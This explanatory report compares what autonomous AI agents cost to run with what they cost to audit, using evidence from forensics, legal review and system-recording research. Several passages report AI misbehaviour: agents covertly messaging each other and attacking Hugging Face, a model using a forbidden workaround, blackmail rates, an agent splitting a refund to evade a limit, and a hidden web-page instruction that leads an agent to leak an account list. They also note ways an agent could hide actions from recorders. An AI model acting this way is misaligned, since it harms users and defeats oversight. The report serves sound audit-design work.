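# The cost of running autonomous AI agents and the cost of auditing them after an incident

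## What are the costs of running an agent and of auditing it?

Between July 7 and 13, 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Three outside researchers then spent six days and roughly $400,000 in AI model credits working out what the agents had done and why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

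*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing an agent system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility from the available evidence. The amount of behaviour to reconstruct is growing. According to Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale, a single lead agent can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. If the cost of audits grows in proportion to the cost of running agents, an organisation can budget a fixed share of its spending for them. If it grows faster, the share of agent activity that the organisation can afford to audit will shrink as that activity expands.

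### Agents, tokens and traces

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or other software. Ordinary code called scaffolding assembles the model's input, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the most text it can take in at once. According to the news item *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a context window of 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and can write up to 128,000 tokens in reply.

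Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A trace (or transcript) is the stored record of one agent run: the messages, the tool calls, the tool outputs and, if the operator keeps it, the chain of thought. Sources differ on how much a trace should contain. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) uses the term "activity logs" for records of certain inputs and outputs. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) ask developers to keep all inputs and outputs by default, for the model and for each component of the scaffolding, with timestamps and identifiers. Keeping more gives investigators more evidence, but also more to store and read. Single traces from the July 2026 incident often ran to many millions of tokens, several times what Claude Opus 5 can take in at once.

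### What a run costs

Run cost is what an organisation spends on the agents' own activity. It covers the tokens the model generates, the tokens it reads, and the computing its tools use, such as the servers where a coding agent runs tests. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens Claude Fable 5.2 generates and $8 per million it reads for the first time. Text the provider has already processed and cached costs $0.20 per million tokens to read again.

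The last price matters more than its size suggests, because at each step the scaffolding typically sends the model the whole history of the run so far. For *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. They found that such work takes about a thousand times as many tokens as a chat about code, and that input accounts for most of the bill. In their breakdown of Claude Sonnet 4.5's spending, rereading cached tokens was the largest expense in every phase, even though a generated token cost about 80 times as much as a cached one.

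Suppose a shop's customer-service agent handles one refund request in thirty-odd steps, reading 25,000 tokens of new text, writing 5,000 and rereading 500,000 from the cache. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the new text costs 20 cents, the writing 20 cents and the rereading 10 cents, so the run costs 50 cents, excluding tool computing and any separate charge for writing to the cache.

The next run on the same request might well cost a different amount. Bai and colleagues found that runs of one task differed by up to 30 times in tokens, although the most expensive of four runs cost on average only about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports a spread of 1.34 times between reruns of an identical task description. The thirtyfold gap is therefore an extreme, but even ordinary variation makes run cost an imprecise measure of how much there is to explain. In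 the more expensive runs, Bai and colleagues found agents repeatedly viewing and editing the same files, which gives an auditor more to read but perhaps nothing new to explain.

### What an audit costs

Audit cost is what an organisation or outside investigator spends to find out, after an incident, what the agents did and why. It includes computing, money and working hours, and some of it is spent long before anyone knows there will be an audit.

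| Component | What it pays for | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Capturing messages, tool calls and results as the agent works | Every run |
| Storage | Keeping traces and copies of the files the agent worked on | Every run, until deletion |
| Collecting evidence | Finding the relevant traces and obtaining logs from other systems or companies | After an incident |
| Reading | Going through the traces, by people or by AI models | After an incident |
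| Linking events | Matching each effect to the agent and step that caused it, and putting events in order | After an incident |
| Testing explanations | Rerunning the agent with something changed | After an incident |
| Checking findings | Verifying what human or AI readers concluded | After an incident |
| Writing up | Drafting, review and the removal of confidential material | After an incident |

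Recording an agent's actions need not slow it much. Nian and colleagues cite a system that checks and records each tool call in a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Storage costs depend on how long the operator keeps the records. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention by default for its Fable models. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it when an investigation opens, and setting a longer period from the start where agents handle money or sensitive accounts.

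Spending less on these two items tends to mean more labour later. The traces that Wijk and colleagues received had no times for individual actions, so they had to devise a way to estimate them before they could put events in order. Several parties may also hold parts of the evidence. *Visibility into AI Agents* points out that the company deploying an agent can log its overall behaviour, while the provider of a tool sees what the tool did. Somebody has to obtain both records and match them.

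### What happened, how it was possible, and why

These costs depend heavily on what the auditor has to find out. Suppose the refund agent pays $480 to a customer whose order cost $48, and the shop requires a person to approve any refund above $100.

To establish what happened, the shop needs the tool call with the amount in it, the payment provider's confirmation and the record of approvals. This takes minutes with good records but may be impossible with poor ones. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so an auditor knows the call took place but cannot reconstruct it. They also prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field, such as an approval, and no relevant record contains that field, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events the log holds.

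To find out how the payment was possible, the auditor has to examine the systems around the agent. If an engineer had rewritten the refund tool a week earlier and dropped the approval check, for example, the trace would show the successful payment but not the missing check. The auditor needs the tool's permissions, the version of the scaffolding and the history of changes to both, which Ezell and colleagues list as evidence separate from the activity log. Some of this evidence may belong to the model's developer or the payment company, and an outside investigator has to ask for it.

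It is harder still to establish why the agent entered $480, because several explanations fit the same payment. The agent may have misread "48.0", the customer's email may have contained a hidden instruction (prompt injection), or the agent may have understood the rule and deliberately evaded it. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a paper on "model forensics", argues that a simple filter is enough against a confused model, but that a model deliberately subverting its controls will get past it. In the shop's case, a hard limit of $100 per refund would stop a misreading but not an agent willing to split the $480 into five refunds of $96.

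An investigator would naturally start with the agent's chain of thought, but Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that led to the action. To test an explanation, the investigator needs a counterfactual rerun, which restarts the agent from an earlier point with one thing changed, such as removing the suspicious sentence from the email. This requires at least the saved message history and a snapshot of the files, and outside services may have changed since the original run.

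One rerun proves little, because the same model can act differently on the same input. The forensics researchers describe a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a change to a software library while existing errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model used a forbidden workaround. The researchers varied the number of errors and found that the model used the workaround less often when there were fewer to fix. They also asked it, in the third person, whether the errors should stay, and it never said they should. Finally, they let it choose the scope of a review, with one option too narrow to expose the workaround. It did not choose that option more often when it had used the workaround. They concluded that the model was avoiding work and found no substantial evidence of anything worse, though they acknowledged that the last test could have missed it.

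Each of those experiments needs many runs. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), distinguishing a rate of 13% from a rate of 5% takes about 200 runs of each version. For the refund agent, whose original run cost 50 cents, testing one explanation would therefore take 400 reruns and cost up to $200 in computing. Larger effects take fewer runs to detect. In work by Hopman and colleagues, cited by the same researchers, removing one instruction lowered the rate of blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 from 86% to 18%. A dozen runs of each version would normally reveal a difference that large.

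Not every audit has to go this far. Nian and colleagues want an audit's verdict to cover the action, its context, compliance, responsibility and the integrity of the evidence, but they do not include motive. A shop that discovers the missing approval check may reasonably restore it and stop there. In other cases investigators stop because they lack the evidence. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a malicious email extract private data. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories describe what happened but omit the information needed to show how and why the agent complied. Without it, they could not tell whether the agent had mistaken the email's hidden commands for a user's request or had recognised them and obeyed anyway.

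The $400,000 in the July case likewise paid for only part of a full audit. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the investigators could read the main model's reasoning but could not query or rerun the model. Two of the three investigators work at METR, a research organisation. In July, METR had proposed that investigations also trace such behaviour back to training, which it estimated could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

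### The audit ratio and the growth exponent

The audit ratio is the cost of auditing an activity divided by the cost of running it. If running the refund agent cost $0.50 and an employee who costs $60 an hour needs one hour to find out what it did and how, the ratio is 120. If the audit also requires $200 of reruns, the ratio is 520.

A high ratio does not mean that auditing grows faster than running. Growth is a matter of how the audit cost changes when the run gets bigger, and the growth exponent measures it. It is the number *a* in

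audit cost = *k* × (run cost)^*a*

where *k* is a constant. With an exponent of 1, doubling the run doubles the audit and the ratio stays where it was. Above 1 the ratio rises with the size of the run, and below 1 it falls. The table follows three imaginary organisations.

| Run cost | Audit cost: ten times the run, exponent 1 | Audit cost: 1% of the run at first, exponent 1.5 | Audit cost: ten times the run at first, exponent 0.5 |
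|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| $1 million | $10 million | $316,000 | $316,000 |
| $10 million | $100 million | $10 million | $1 million |

The first organisation's audits are expensive at every size of run, but their cost never grows faster than that of the runs. The organisation with an exponent of 1.5 spends very little on auditing its smallest runs, but when a run costs $10 million, the audit costs as much as the run. For a $1 million run, its audit costs the same as that of the organisation with an exponent of 0.5, whose ratio of audit cost to run cost is falling. A single incident therefore gives the ratio but not the exponent. Estimating the exponent requires incidents of very different sizes, audited to the same depth. If one of two audits costs twice as much as it should for an unrelated reason, the estimate shifts by 0.3 when the runs differ tenfold in cost,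 and by 0.1 when they differ a thousandfold.

Small incidents can also be misleading because part of the cost of every audit is fixed. Suppose $50 of the $60 spent auditing the refund pays for getting access to the systems and finding the right trace, which would take just as long for a bigger run. A run ten times the size would then cost $5 to carry out and $150 to audit. The ratio of audit cost to run cost would drop from 120 to 30, and the exponent between the two sizes would be only about 0.4.

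The ratio also depends on prices. Anthropic's charges for reading and writing fell by a fifth between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. A cut like that makes the run and the automated part of the audit cheaper, but the employee's hour still costs $60, so the ratio in dollars rises even though the amount of work hasn't changed. Comparisons across years need constant prices, or separate counts of tokens and hours.

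An organisation's yearly audit spending can grow at a different rate from the cost of auditing one incident. If the shop gains ten times as many customers and its agent handles each refund as before, it can expect ten times as many incidents at the same cost each. Yearly audit spending then rises in step with yearly run spending, whatever the exponent for a single incident. If the shop instead gives its agent tasks ten times as long, and the chance of a serious error rises in proportion to the number of steps, it faces ten times as many incidents, each larger and more expensive to audit. Run spending grows tenfold, while yearly audit spending grows about 316 times with an exponent of 1.5 and 25 times with an exponent of 0.4. If the shop audited only as many incidents a year as before, it would leave nine in ten unexplained, and yearly audit spending would still grow about 32 times with an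 exponent of 1.5 and 2.5 times with an exponent of 0.4.

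## What did investigating computer intrusions cost before AI agents?

Digital forensics is the recovery and examination of evidence from computers, phones and other devices. Police forces, companies and security specialists have used it for decades to reconstruct what people did on computers. Their work provides some of the few measurements of how long a reconstruction takes compared with the original activity.

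### A half-hour break-in

The Honeynet Project, a loose group of security experts, put vulnerable computers on the internet and secretly watched what intruders did to them. In January 2001 it released copies of the disks from one such machine, a Linux server that an intruder had broken into, and invited anyone to investigate. Contestants had five weeks to find out how the intruder got in, list the files he or she had added or changed, explain what the intruder's programs did and put the events in order. They also had to write reports for managers and for other system administrators, and record the hours they spent.

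*Digital sleuthing uncovers hacking costs* (Lemos, 2001) reported that the intruder in the Honeynet Project's Forensic Challenge broke in within a minute and stayed for less than half an hour. The project's *Results of The Forensic Challenge* gives the hours spent on 12 of the 13 entries, which were the work of 17 people. The average was 48 hours per investigation, or 34 hours per person. The organisers compared the 34 hours with the intruder's half hour and announced a ratio of about 60 to 1. But two of the entries came from teams, so the better figure for a whole investigation is 48 hours, which gives a ratio of 96 to 1.

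The average investigation took 48 hours and cost $2,067, based on an annual salary of $70,000 per investigator. To reach that figure, 28% must be added to the hourly wage of $33.65, presumably for benefits. The organisers also estimated that a consulting firm charging $300 an hour would have cost $22,620, but they based this on the average of the five longest investigations, about 75 hours. For 48 hours, the firm would have charged $14,400.

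The quickest entrants spent 10 hours and the slowest team 104, although everyone had the same disks. Experience explains little of the gap. The entrant with 11 years in the field took 15 hours, but two with eight years and one with three each took about 40. Differences like these make it hard to measure how audit cost grows with the size of an incident. If one of the quickest entrants audited one incident and the slowest team audited another ten times as large, the estimated growth exponent would be too high by about 1, so a cost that really grew in proportion to incident size would appear to grow with its square. Even if one incident were a thousand times the size of the other, the exponent would be too high by about 0.3.

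The hours don't represent finished work either. Most contestants stopped because they ran out of time, and nearly every one found something the others had missed. Checking the entries also took time. David Dittrich, the lead judge, told Lemos that he had probably spent more than 100 hours on the contest. The intruder's half hour is also an underestimate, since it excludes any time spent beforehand finding or writing the tools. The organisers noted that this was not the intruder's first break-in.

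An administrator could have reinstalled the server's software and put the machine back in service in 30 minutes, but wouldn't have learned whether the intruder had stolen passwords or moved on to other computers. Dittrich said that intruders had broken into some machines at the University of Washington, where he worked, five times. Still, the organisers didn't think every intrusion deserved a full investigation. Fred Cohen, who taught forensics and worked on real cases, told Lemos that investigations could easily cost $20,000 per computer and that companies were reluctant to pay that much when nobody could guarantee a result.

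### More evidence than examiners

The Honeynet Project's conference talk *Honeynets and digital forensics* (2004), given a few years after the contest, listed the group's biggest challenges as too much data, not enough time and not enough skilled people. It proposed automating as much of the work as possible.

The amount of data kept growing. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, estimated in *An inspection into how well the police and other agencies use digital forensics* (2022) that an average smartphone held 16 gigabytes in 2013 and that phones could hold 128 gigabytes by 2022. More crimes also involved a device, so examiners received more devices, each holding more data. Examining a single device can take days or even weeks, according to Computer Weekly.

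The inspectors found more than 25,000 devices waiting for examination, and thought the true number was higher. Some forces began work on a device within weeks, while others took up to 18 months. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Collapsing forensic science system is a national scandal in the making*, a press release about a February 2026 parliamentary report, later put the backlog at more than 20,000 devices. ITV News' *'Reporting the case is my biggest regret'* (2026) reports that the number has stayed nearly constant since 2019.

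These figures show that forces never had enough capacity to catch up, but not that investigation costs grow faster than the activity under investigation. If a backlog stays level, devices are leaving the queue about as fast as they enter it. To work out whether the cost per device or per gigabyte has risen, one would need to know what the forces spend. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords committee concerned over digital forensics backlog* reported that Sarah Jones, the policing minister, admitted to the Lords committee that ministers knew neither the spending nor the extent of the delays.

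Spending more money can clear a backlog, but it doesn't always. HMIC's earlier inspection report, *What specialist resources are available to investigators?*, describes a force that spent over £180,000 in a year on sending devices to private companies and still had a nine-month backlog. By June 2026, the Arkansas state crime laboratory had assigned every mobile device case to an examiner, and none dated from before March. Waits there had once lasted several months. Forensic Magazine's *Arkansas Crime Lab Eliminates Digital Evidence Backlog* attributes the improvement to more staff and a better workflow.

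### Triage and what it misses

Police forces that cannot examine every device fully use triage, a quick first examination that decides which devices get a full one, and in what order. Some forces put equipment in police stations so that frontline officers could do this themselves. HMICFRS found that every force also graded its cases by priority, based mainly on what police knew about the case when they seized the device.

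This grading can go wrong because the most important evidence may be something nobody suspected. HMICFRS warned that a device in the queue might contain material on child sexual abuse, drugs or firearms that, in some forces, could go unnoticed for many months. Forces rarely reviewed a grade unless an investigator asked them to, so a device that started with a low priority tended to keep it.

Triage also takes work. The University of Exeter's *“Ineffective” organisation of police digital forensics slowing down investigations* reports on a study of 35 police forces between 2012 and 2022, which found that a widely used scoring tool, the Case Prioritization Matrix, gave examiners and officers extra tasks that affected the speed of their work.

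Even good triage does more to lower the cost per device than to slow the growth of the total cost as devices increase. Suppose a first look costs $100, a full examination costs $2,000, and one device in ten gets the full examination. The average cost per device falls from $2,000 to $300. But a force that receives ten times as many devices still pays ten times as much, because every device needs a first look and a tenth still need a full examination, so the exponent stays at 1. To lower it, the force would have to make the first look cheaper as the number of devices grew, or fully examine a smaller and smaller share of them, which would probably mean missing more evidence.

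### What lawyers pay to read documents

Lawyers also have to review large volumes of data, and researchers have measured their costs in more detail. In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a procedure called discovery. A company that receives such a demand may have to search millions of emails and files, and must withhold privileged ones, such as confidential exchanges with its lawyers.

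*Where the Money Goes* (2012), a study by the research organisation RAND, uses cost data on 57 cases from eight very large companies. Finding and gathering the documents typically took 8% of the spending. Processing, which includes removing duplicates and converting files by computer, took 19%. The remaining 73% went on review, in which people, mostly lawyers at outside firms, read the documents and decided which to hand over. RAND cautions that the companies and cases are not a representative sample.

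Faster reading could not reduce that share by much. The most optimistic claim RAND found was 100 documents an hour, or 36 seconds each. A trained speed reader can skim about 1,000 words a minute while understanding roughly half of them, and so could cover at most 600 words in 36 seconds, with no time to think about the decision. Lower pay was also unlikely to help much, since RAND judged that temporary lawyers' pay in the United States was probably already as low as it would go.

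Human review was also inconsistent. In one test that RAND describes, seven teams of lawyers with similar training and the same instructions reviewed 28,000 documents, sorted into 12,000 groups. The strictest team judged 23% of the groups relevant, and the most lenient judged 54% relevant.

RAND favored predictive coding, in which lawyers judge a sample of documents and software uses their decisions to score the rest. One study suggested it would have saved about 80% of the lawyers' hours, not counting the software vendor's fee. None of the eight companies was using it for review.

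### Computer-assisted review against human readers

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event hosted by the US standards agency NIST, tested such software in 2009. The organisers wrote mock legal requests for documents on particular subjects, and teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron using any mixture of software and people. Law students and professional reviewers separately judged a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request, and a senior lawyer made the final decision on any judgment a team disputed.

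The University of Waterloo's team began with ordinary searches and judged the relevance of about 12,500 documents across four requests. It used these judgments to train software that estimated how likely each remaining document was to be relevant. The team then read the highest-scoring documents first, spending about three seconds on each. A company called H5 took on a fifth request, using many very precise search queries that it refined by checking samples.

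Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a method finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant.

| Request | Documents read by the software team | Recall: assisted / manual | Precision: assisted / manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 6,145 | 78% / 76% | 91% / 5% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 12,646 | 67% / 80% | 88% / 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 4,369 | 87% / 25% | 69% / 13% |
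| Destruction of documents | 20,000 | 76% / 37% | 84% / 26% |
| Fantasy football and betting | 34,446 | 76% / 79% | 91% / 89% |
| Average | 15,521 | 77% / 59% | 85% / 32% |

The assisted reviews were much more precise than the manual ones on average. Their average recall was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the manual reviewers found more of the relevant documents on two of the five requests. The assisted reviews more clearly saved effort, since people on the software teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection. Waterloo spent about 30 hours per request, whereas reading every document at RAND's rate of 100 an hour would have taken about 8,400 hours.

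Most of the human reviewers' misses were clear mistakes. Of 211 relevant documents they rejected on two of the requests, 65% were indisputably relevant. One of these, for the request about document destruction, was a message whose sender planned to be shredding until 11 a.m. Reasonable people could disagree about 4% of the 211.

The comparison favours the software because it covers only two of the eleven teams that took part, chosen as the most likely to beat manual review. A member of the Waterloo team also helped to make the comparison. But the manual reviewers had more detailed guidance for some requests, and their samples contained a higher proportion of relevant documents than the full collection, which should have made those documents easier to spot.

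The number of documents people had to read, which also bears on the growth exponent, depended less on the size of the collection than on how much relevant material there was. On average, the software teams read about two documents for each one they handed over. In the previous year's exercise, H5 worked on a collection eight times as large, with 6.9 million documents, and read only 7,992 of them, with a recall of 62% and a precision of 81%. The requests were different, so the exponent can't be calculated from these figures. But they suggest that when a collection grows and the relevant part of it does not, human effort may hardly grow at all, although the computer still has to process every document.

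Later work reduced the human role further. The method in Cormack and Grossman (2015), *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, needs only a short query or a single relevant document to start, and learns from each judgment the reviewer makes. Human help in choosing what to read next may not even be useful. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, report a 2016 TREC exercise in which a fully automatic method scored 0.71 and two human-assisted methods scored 0.67 and 0.51, where the score is the level at which precision and recall are equal. They caution that other differences between the methods may account for some of the gap.

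### From intruders and emails to agents

Agent traces pose the same problem of volume. A trace of 10 million tokens contains about 7.5 million words. RAND's speed reader would need 125 hours to skim it and would understand half. Organisations with thousands of such traces will need triage, which will have the same weakness as police triage if they select traces only by what they already suspect.

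Review will probably remain the largest cost as long as people do the reading. AI models can now read traces themselves, but even if that made review free, the other costs would remain. In RAND's cases, collection and processing made up 27% of the total.

The Honeynet figures transfer less well, because the contestants had to work from what the intruder left on the disks, recovering deleted files and taking apart unfamiliar programs to learn what the programs did. The Project had recorded every key the intruder pressed but withheld the recording until the contest ended. An agent's trace resembles that recording, so an investigator who has the trace can skip much of the work that took up the 48 hours. Some work remains, such as establishing what a command changed on another machine, unless a provenance system has recorded which process altered which file.

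The contest's organizers asked entrants for the who, what, where, when and how of the break-in, "and maybe even the Why", since investigators can learn little about motive from a disk. With an agent, investigators can at least start looking for a motive in its chain of thought, if the operator kept it.

The savings from document review may be harder to repeat in audits of AI agents. A reviewer can usually tell that an email about shredding is relevant by reading that email alone. An agent's action may look harmless until someone connects it with another agent's action thousands of steps earlier, and software that scores each step separately could rank both near the bottom. Audits may also need higher recall. A recall of 77% was a good result at TREC, but an audit with the same recall could miss the one command that let an agent out of its test environment.

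## What does it cost to record what an agent does?

An auditor can find such a command only if something recorded it. Recording takes extra time, computing and storage, which engineers call capture overhead. This overhead depends partly on where the recording happens. The agent's own software handles prompts, reasoning and tool calls, while the operating system handles files, network connections and processes (running programs).

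### One tool call at two layers

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to download a program and build it. The program's instructions link to a web page with a hidden message telling the agent to run a setup script first. The agent runs it with a single shell command. The script sends the computer's list of user accounts to a stranger's server and prints "Setup complete".

The agent's trace contains the user's request, the text of the web page, the agent's reasoning, the command, and the words "Setup complete". It has no record of the account list, because the script printed nothing about it.

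The operating system's record shows that the agent started a shell, that the shell started the script, and that the script opened the account file and connected to an outside address. But it contains neither the user's request nor the hidden message, so it would look the same if the user had asked for the script. The agent's exchanges with the model are encrypted and appear in this record only as network connections.

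*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records both layers and tests it on a similar attack. The tool copies the agent's exchanges with the model inside the encryption library, where the text is still readable, and records what the agent's process and all its descendants do. It then links model replies to actions using which process started which, the timing (an action within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply) and any filename, address or command that appears in both. In the test, the tool merged 521 events into 37, from which a second AI model recognised the attack.

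Running the tool alongside Claude Code, a coding agent, increased the time taken by 3.4% for understanding a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a program. These figures are rough, because Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times with the tool and three times without. The 4.9% increase was about one second on a 23-second task, which a slightly slower reply from the model could explain.

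### Recording in the agent's software

Most agent developers record at the upper layer. OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software, now has conventions for generative AI. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), these conventions standardize the names for the model, operation type and token count, and also cover agents and their tools, but are still officially at the "Development" stage.

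A trace of this kind consists of spans, each describing one operation. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), each span has an identifier, type, status, start time and duration, and may include the operation's input and output. A typical run produces tens to a few hundred spans. With the start times alone, the July investigators would not have had to estimate when each action took place.

Spans do not show which earlier information led the agent to act. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an outdated memory entry at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18. An auditor would find both steps in the trace but would have to work out the connection.

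Recording an agent's actions with OpenTelemetry tracing adds very little time and uses little computing power. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026), tracing added 0.1% to the time an agent took to complete a request. The program that collected the traces used less than 5% of one processor core on average, and 2 GB of memory.

Recording slows a program by a larger percentage when its steps are short. In *ProvLight*, Rosendo, Mattoso and colleagues (2023) measured this for scientific workflows, which are chains of computing tasks whose inputs and outputs researchers want to trace. On a small device with a 600 MHz processor, an older tool called ProvLake added about 0.3 seconds per task, which was 57% of a half-second task but only 6% of a five-second one. Their own tool, also called ProvLight, compresses the data and uses a lighter way of sending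 it. It added only about 1.5% to the half-second tasks.

On a cloud server, even ProvLake added only 1.7% to half-second tasks, or about 9 milliseconds each. That is close to the figure Nian and colleagues cite for an agent's tool call. If each step takes about as long to record, this part of the audit cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, a growth exponent of about 1.

A low-cost record can still be incomplete. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a recorder for AI agents in ten scenarios. The recorder captured every expected model call and every expected tool call made through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools. But it captured only 65% of all the evidence the scenarios called for, because it did not yet handle some types of event.

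Recorders can also fail during a run. A later technical report, also titled *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), explains that by default an error in the recorder never stops the agent. This protects the agent's work, but the agent may continue unrecorded. Nian and colleagues point out that an auditor may later be unable to tell whether a step never happened or wasn't recorded. They suggest that agents may need to log the start and end of each phase of their work.

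Someone could also alter the record later. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven commercial and open-source tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that made changes to stored traces detectable. Digital signatures can make such changes detectable, but whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false record.

### Recording in the operating system

Every program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, for access to files and the network. A recorder in the kernel can therefore cover actions that an agent's own software misses. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) presents CamFlow, a recorder of this kind for Linux. CamFlow produces a provenance graph, which links processes, files and data packets to show where information went. In the setup-script example, an auditor could follow the links from the account file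 through the script to the outside address.

CamFlow added 2% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel, 11% to Postmark (a benchmark that imitates a mail server), and up to 22% to operations on a fast database. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) found similar slowdowns with CamFlow's successor and explained that they vary because a program slows down only when it makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Compiling spends about 10% of its time in the kernel, whereas Postmark spends 85% and makes 253,000 system calls a second.

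Kernel recorders also need upkeep. The second version of PASS, an early provenance system, took over two years and several dozen person-months, and about a third of that effort went into adapting it to a newer Linux kernel. CamFlow's design made updates much easier, but by 2026 nobody was maintaining either system.

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent measurements. The study tested eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel, on three workloads: opening 50,000 web connections, writing 50,000 files of 512 KB each, and starting a trivial program 50,000 times. The table gives the increase in processor time, averaged over ten runs.

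| Point of recording | Type of eBPF program | Network | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the system call | Tracing | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| Start of the system call | Tracepoint | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
| Start of the system call | Kprobe | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| Security check, including its outcome | LSM | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |
| Security check, including its outcome | Tracing | 1.22% | 10.01% | 2.04% |
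| Security check, including its outcome | Kprobe | 1.40% | 12.99% | 2.10% |

The types differ in how the kernel reaches the recorder. It reaches a tracing program through a direct jump, but a kprobe has to interrupt the processor. A tracepoint copies a fixed set of data every time. An LSM program is part of the kernel's own permission checks, so it can record the details of a request and whether the kernel allowed it in a single run. The other types have to run twice to record both.

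The overhead of recording depends more on what the workload does than on the recording method. Recording files adds several times as much overhead as recording connections or processes, partly because the recorder has more details to read. These figures are a lower limit for a full audit record, since each test captured only one type of event, such as file creation.

Houssel and colleagues also tested complete provenance systems and found much higher overhead. CamFlow increased processor time by 45% on the file workload and 55% on the network workload. It also lost 95 to 96% of the events in both of those workloads, though none in the process workload. Three other systems that build graphs also lost most of their events, including SPADE, which lost 91 to 99%.

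Only eAudit lost no data. It recorded 81 types of system call and added 5.9% overhead on the network workload and 12% on the file workload. But it writes a plain stream of events and leaves building a graph for later, so if an incident occurs, the audit has to do some of the work that eAudit skipped during recording.

CamFlow's 45% and earlier 11% figures both come from Postmark, but the tests differ in too many ways to show that the system got worse. The 2017 test ran on a physical machine and measured how long the job took, while the 2026 test ran on a virtual machine with different settings and measured processor time.

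Losing 95% of events can reduce the chance of tracing an incident by more than 95%, because the trace may need several events. Tracing the stolen account list requires at least three: the start of the script, the opening of the file and the connection to the outside server. If each event had an independent 5% chance of being kept, all three would be kept in about one in 8,000 cases.

Agents will rarely produce events as fast as these tests, because they spend much of their time waiting for a model to reply. Compiling code or running a large test suite can still cause a burst, and an agent trying to hide an action could cause one deliberately. A program can also swap a filename after the recorder has read it but before the kernel uses it, leaving a harmless name in the record. Houssel and colleagues found that 69% of Linux system calls take at least one argument that a program could change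 in this way. LSM programs are less vulnerable because they read the arguments after the kernel has copied them.

### Recording inputs and replaying the rest

Most of what a computer does follows from its starting state and a small amount of unpredictable input, such as keystrokes, data from the network and the time of day. If a recorder saves the starting state and those inputs, the computer can repeat its earlier work exactly and recreate any intermediate result. This technique is called deterministic record and replay.

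For *Eidetic Systems* (2014), Devecsery, Chow and colleagues built Arnold, a version of Linux that could recover any past state of a user's programs and trace where each byte came from. Four of them ran it on their own workstations for 16 to 25 days. It stored 0.8 to 2.6 GB a day, so a 4 TB disk, which then cost about $150, would last at least four years.

Arnold kept its records small by leaving out whatever it could predict or regenerate. For example, many system calls almost always return the same value, so Arnold logged only the exceptions. Across eight test workloads, its records were on average 411 times smaller than a full log of the inputs, whereas ordinary file compression made the log only six times smaller.

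Recording with Arnold slowed most programs by less than 12%, or less than 8% with a separate disk for the log. The worst case was downloading a large collection of source code, which took about twice as long on one disk because Arnold saved all the data twice. With a separate disk, the download took only 15% longer than it did without recording.

Arnold's users waited longer when they asked a question. One user asked how a wrong citation had got into a paper. Arnold traced it from the finished document back through the typesetting programs and a bibliography file to a web page the user had been reading. This took 209 seconds, compared with 96 seconds for the original work.

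| Question | Original activity | Plain replay | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the wrong citation come from? | 96 s | 2.2 s | 210 s |
| What else did the wrong citation affect? | 30 s | 1.6 s | 111 s |
| Did an attack on a web server leak its private key? | 114 s | 0.1 s | 20 s |
| What data did the attack leak, and from where? | 230 s | 0.4 s | 235 s |

Plain replay is fast because it skips the time the original programs spent waiting for users and networks. Nearly all the time goes to tracking individual bytes through the programs. For the web server, the time needed for an answer rose roughly in proportion to the number of requests the server had handled, which again suggests an exponent of about 1.

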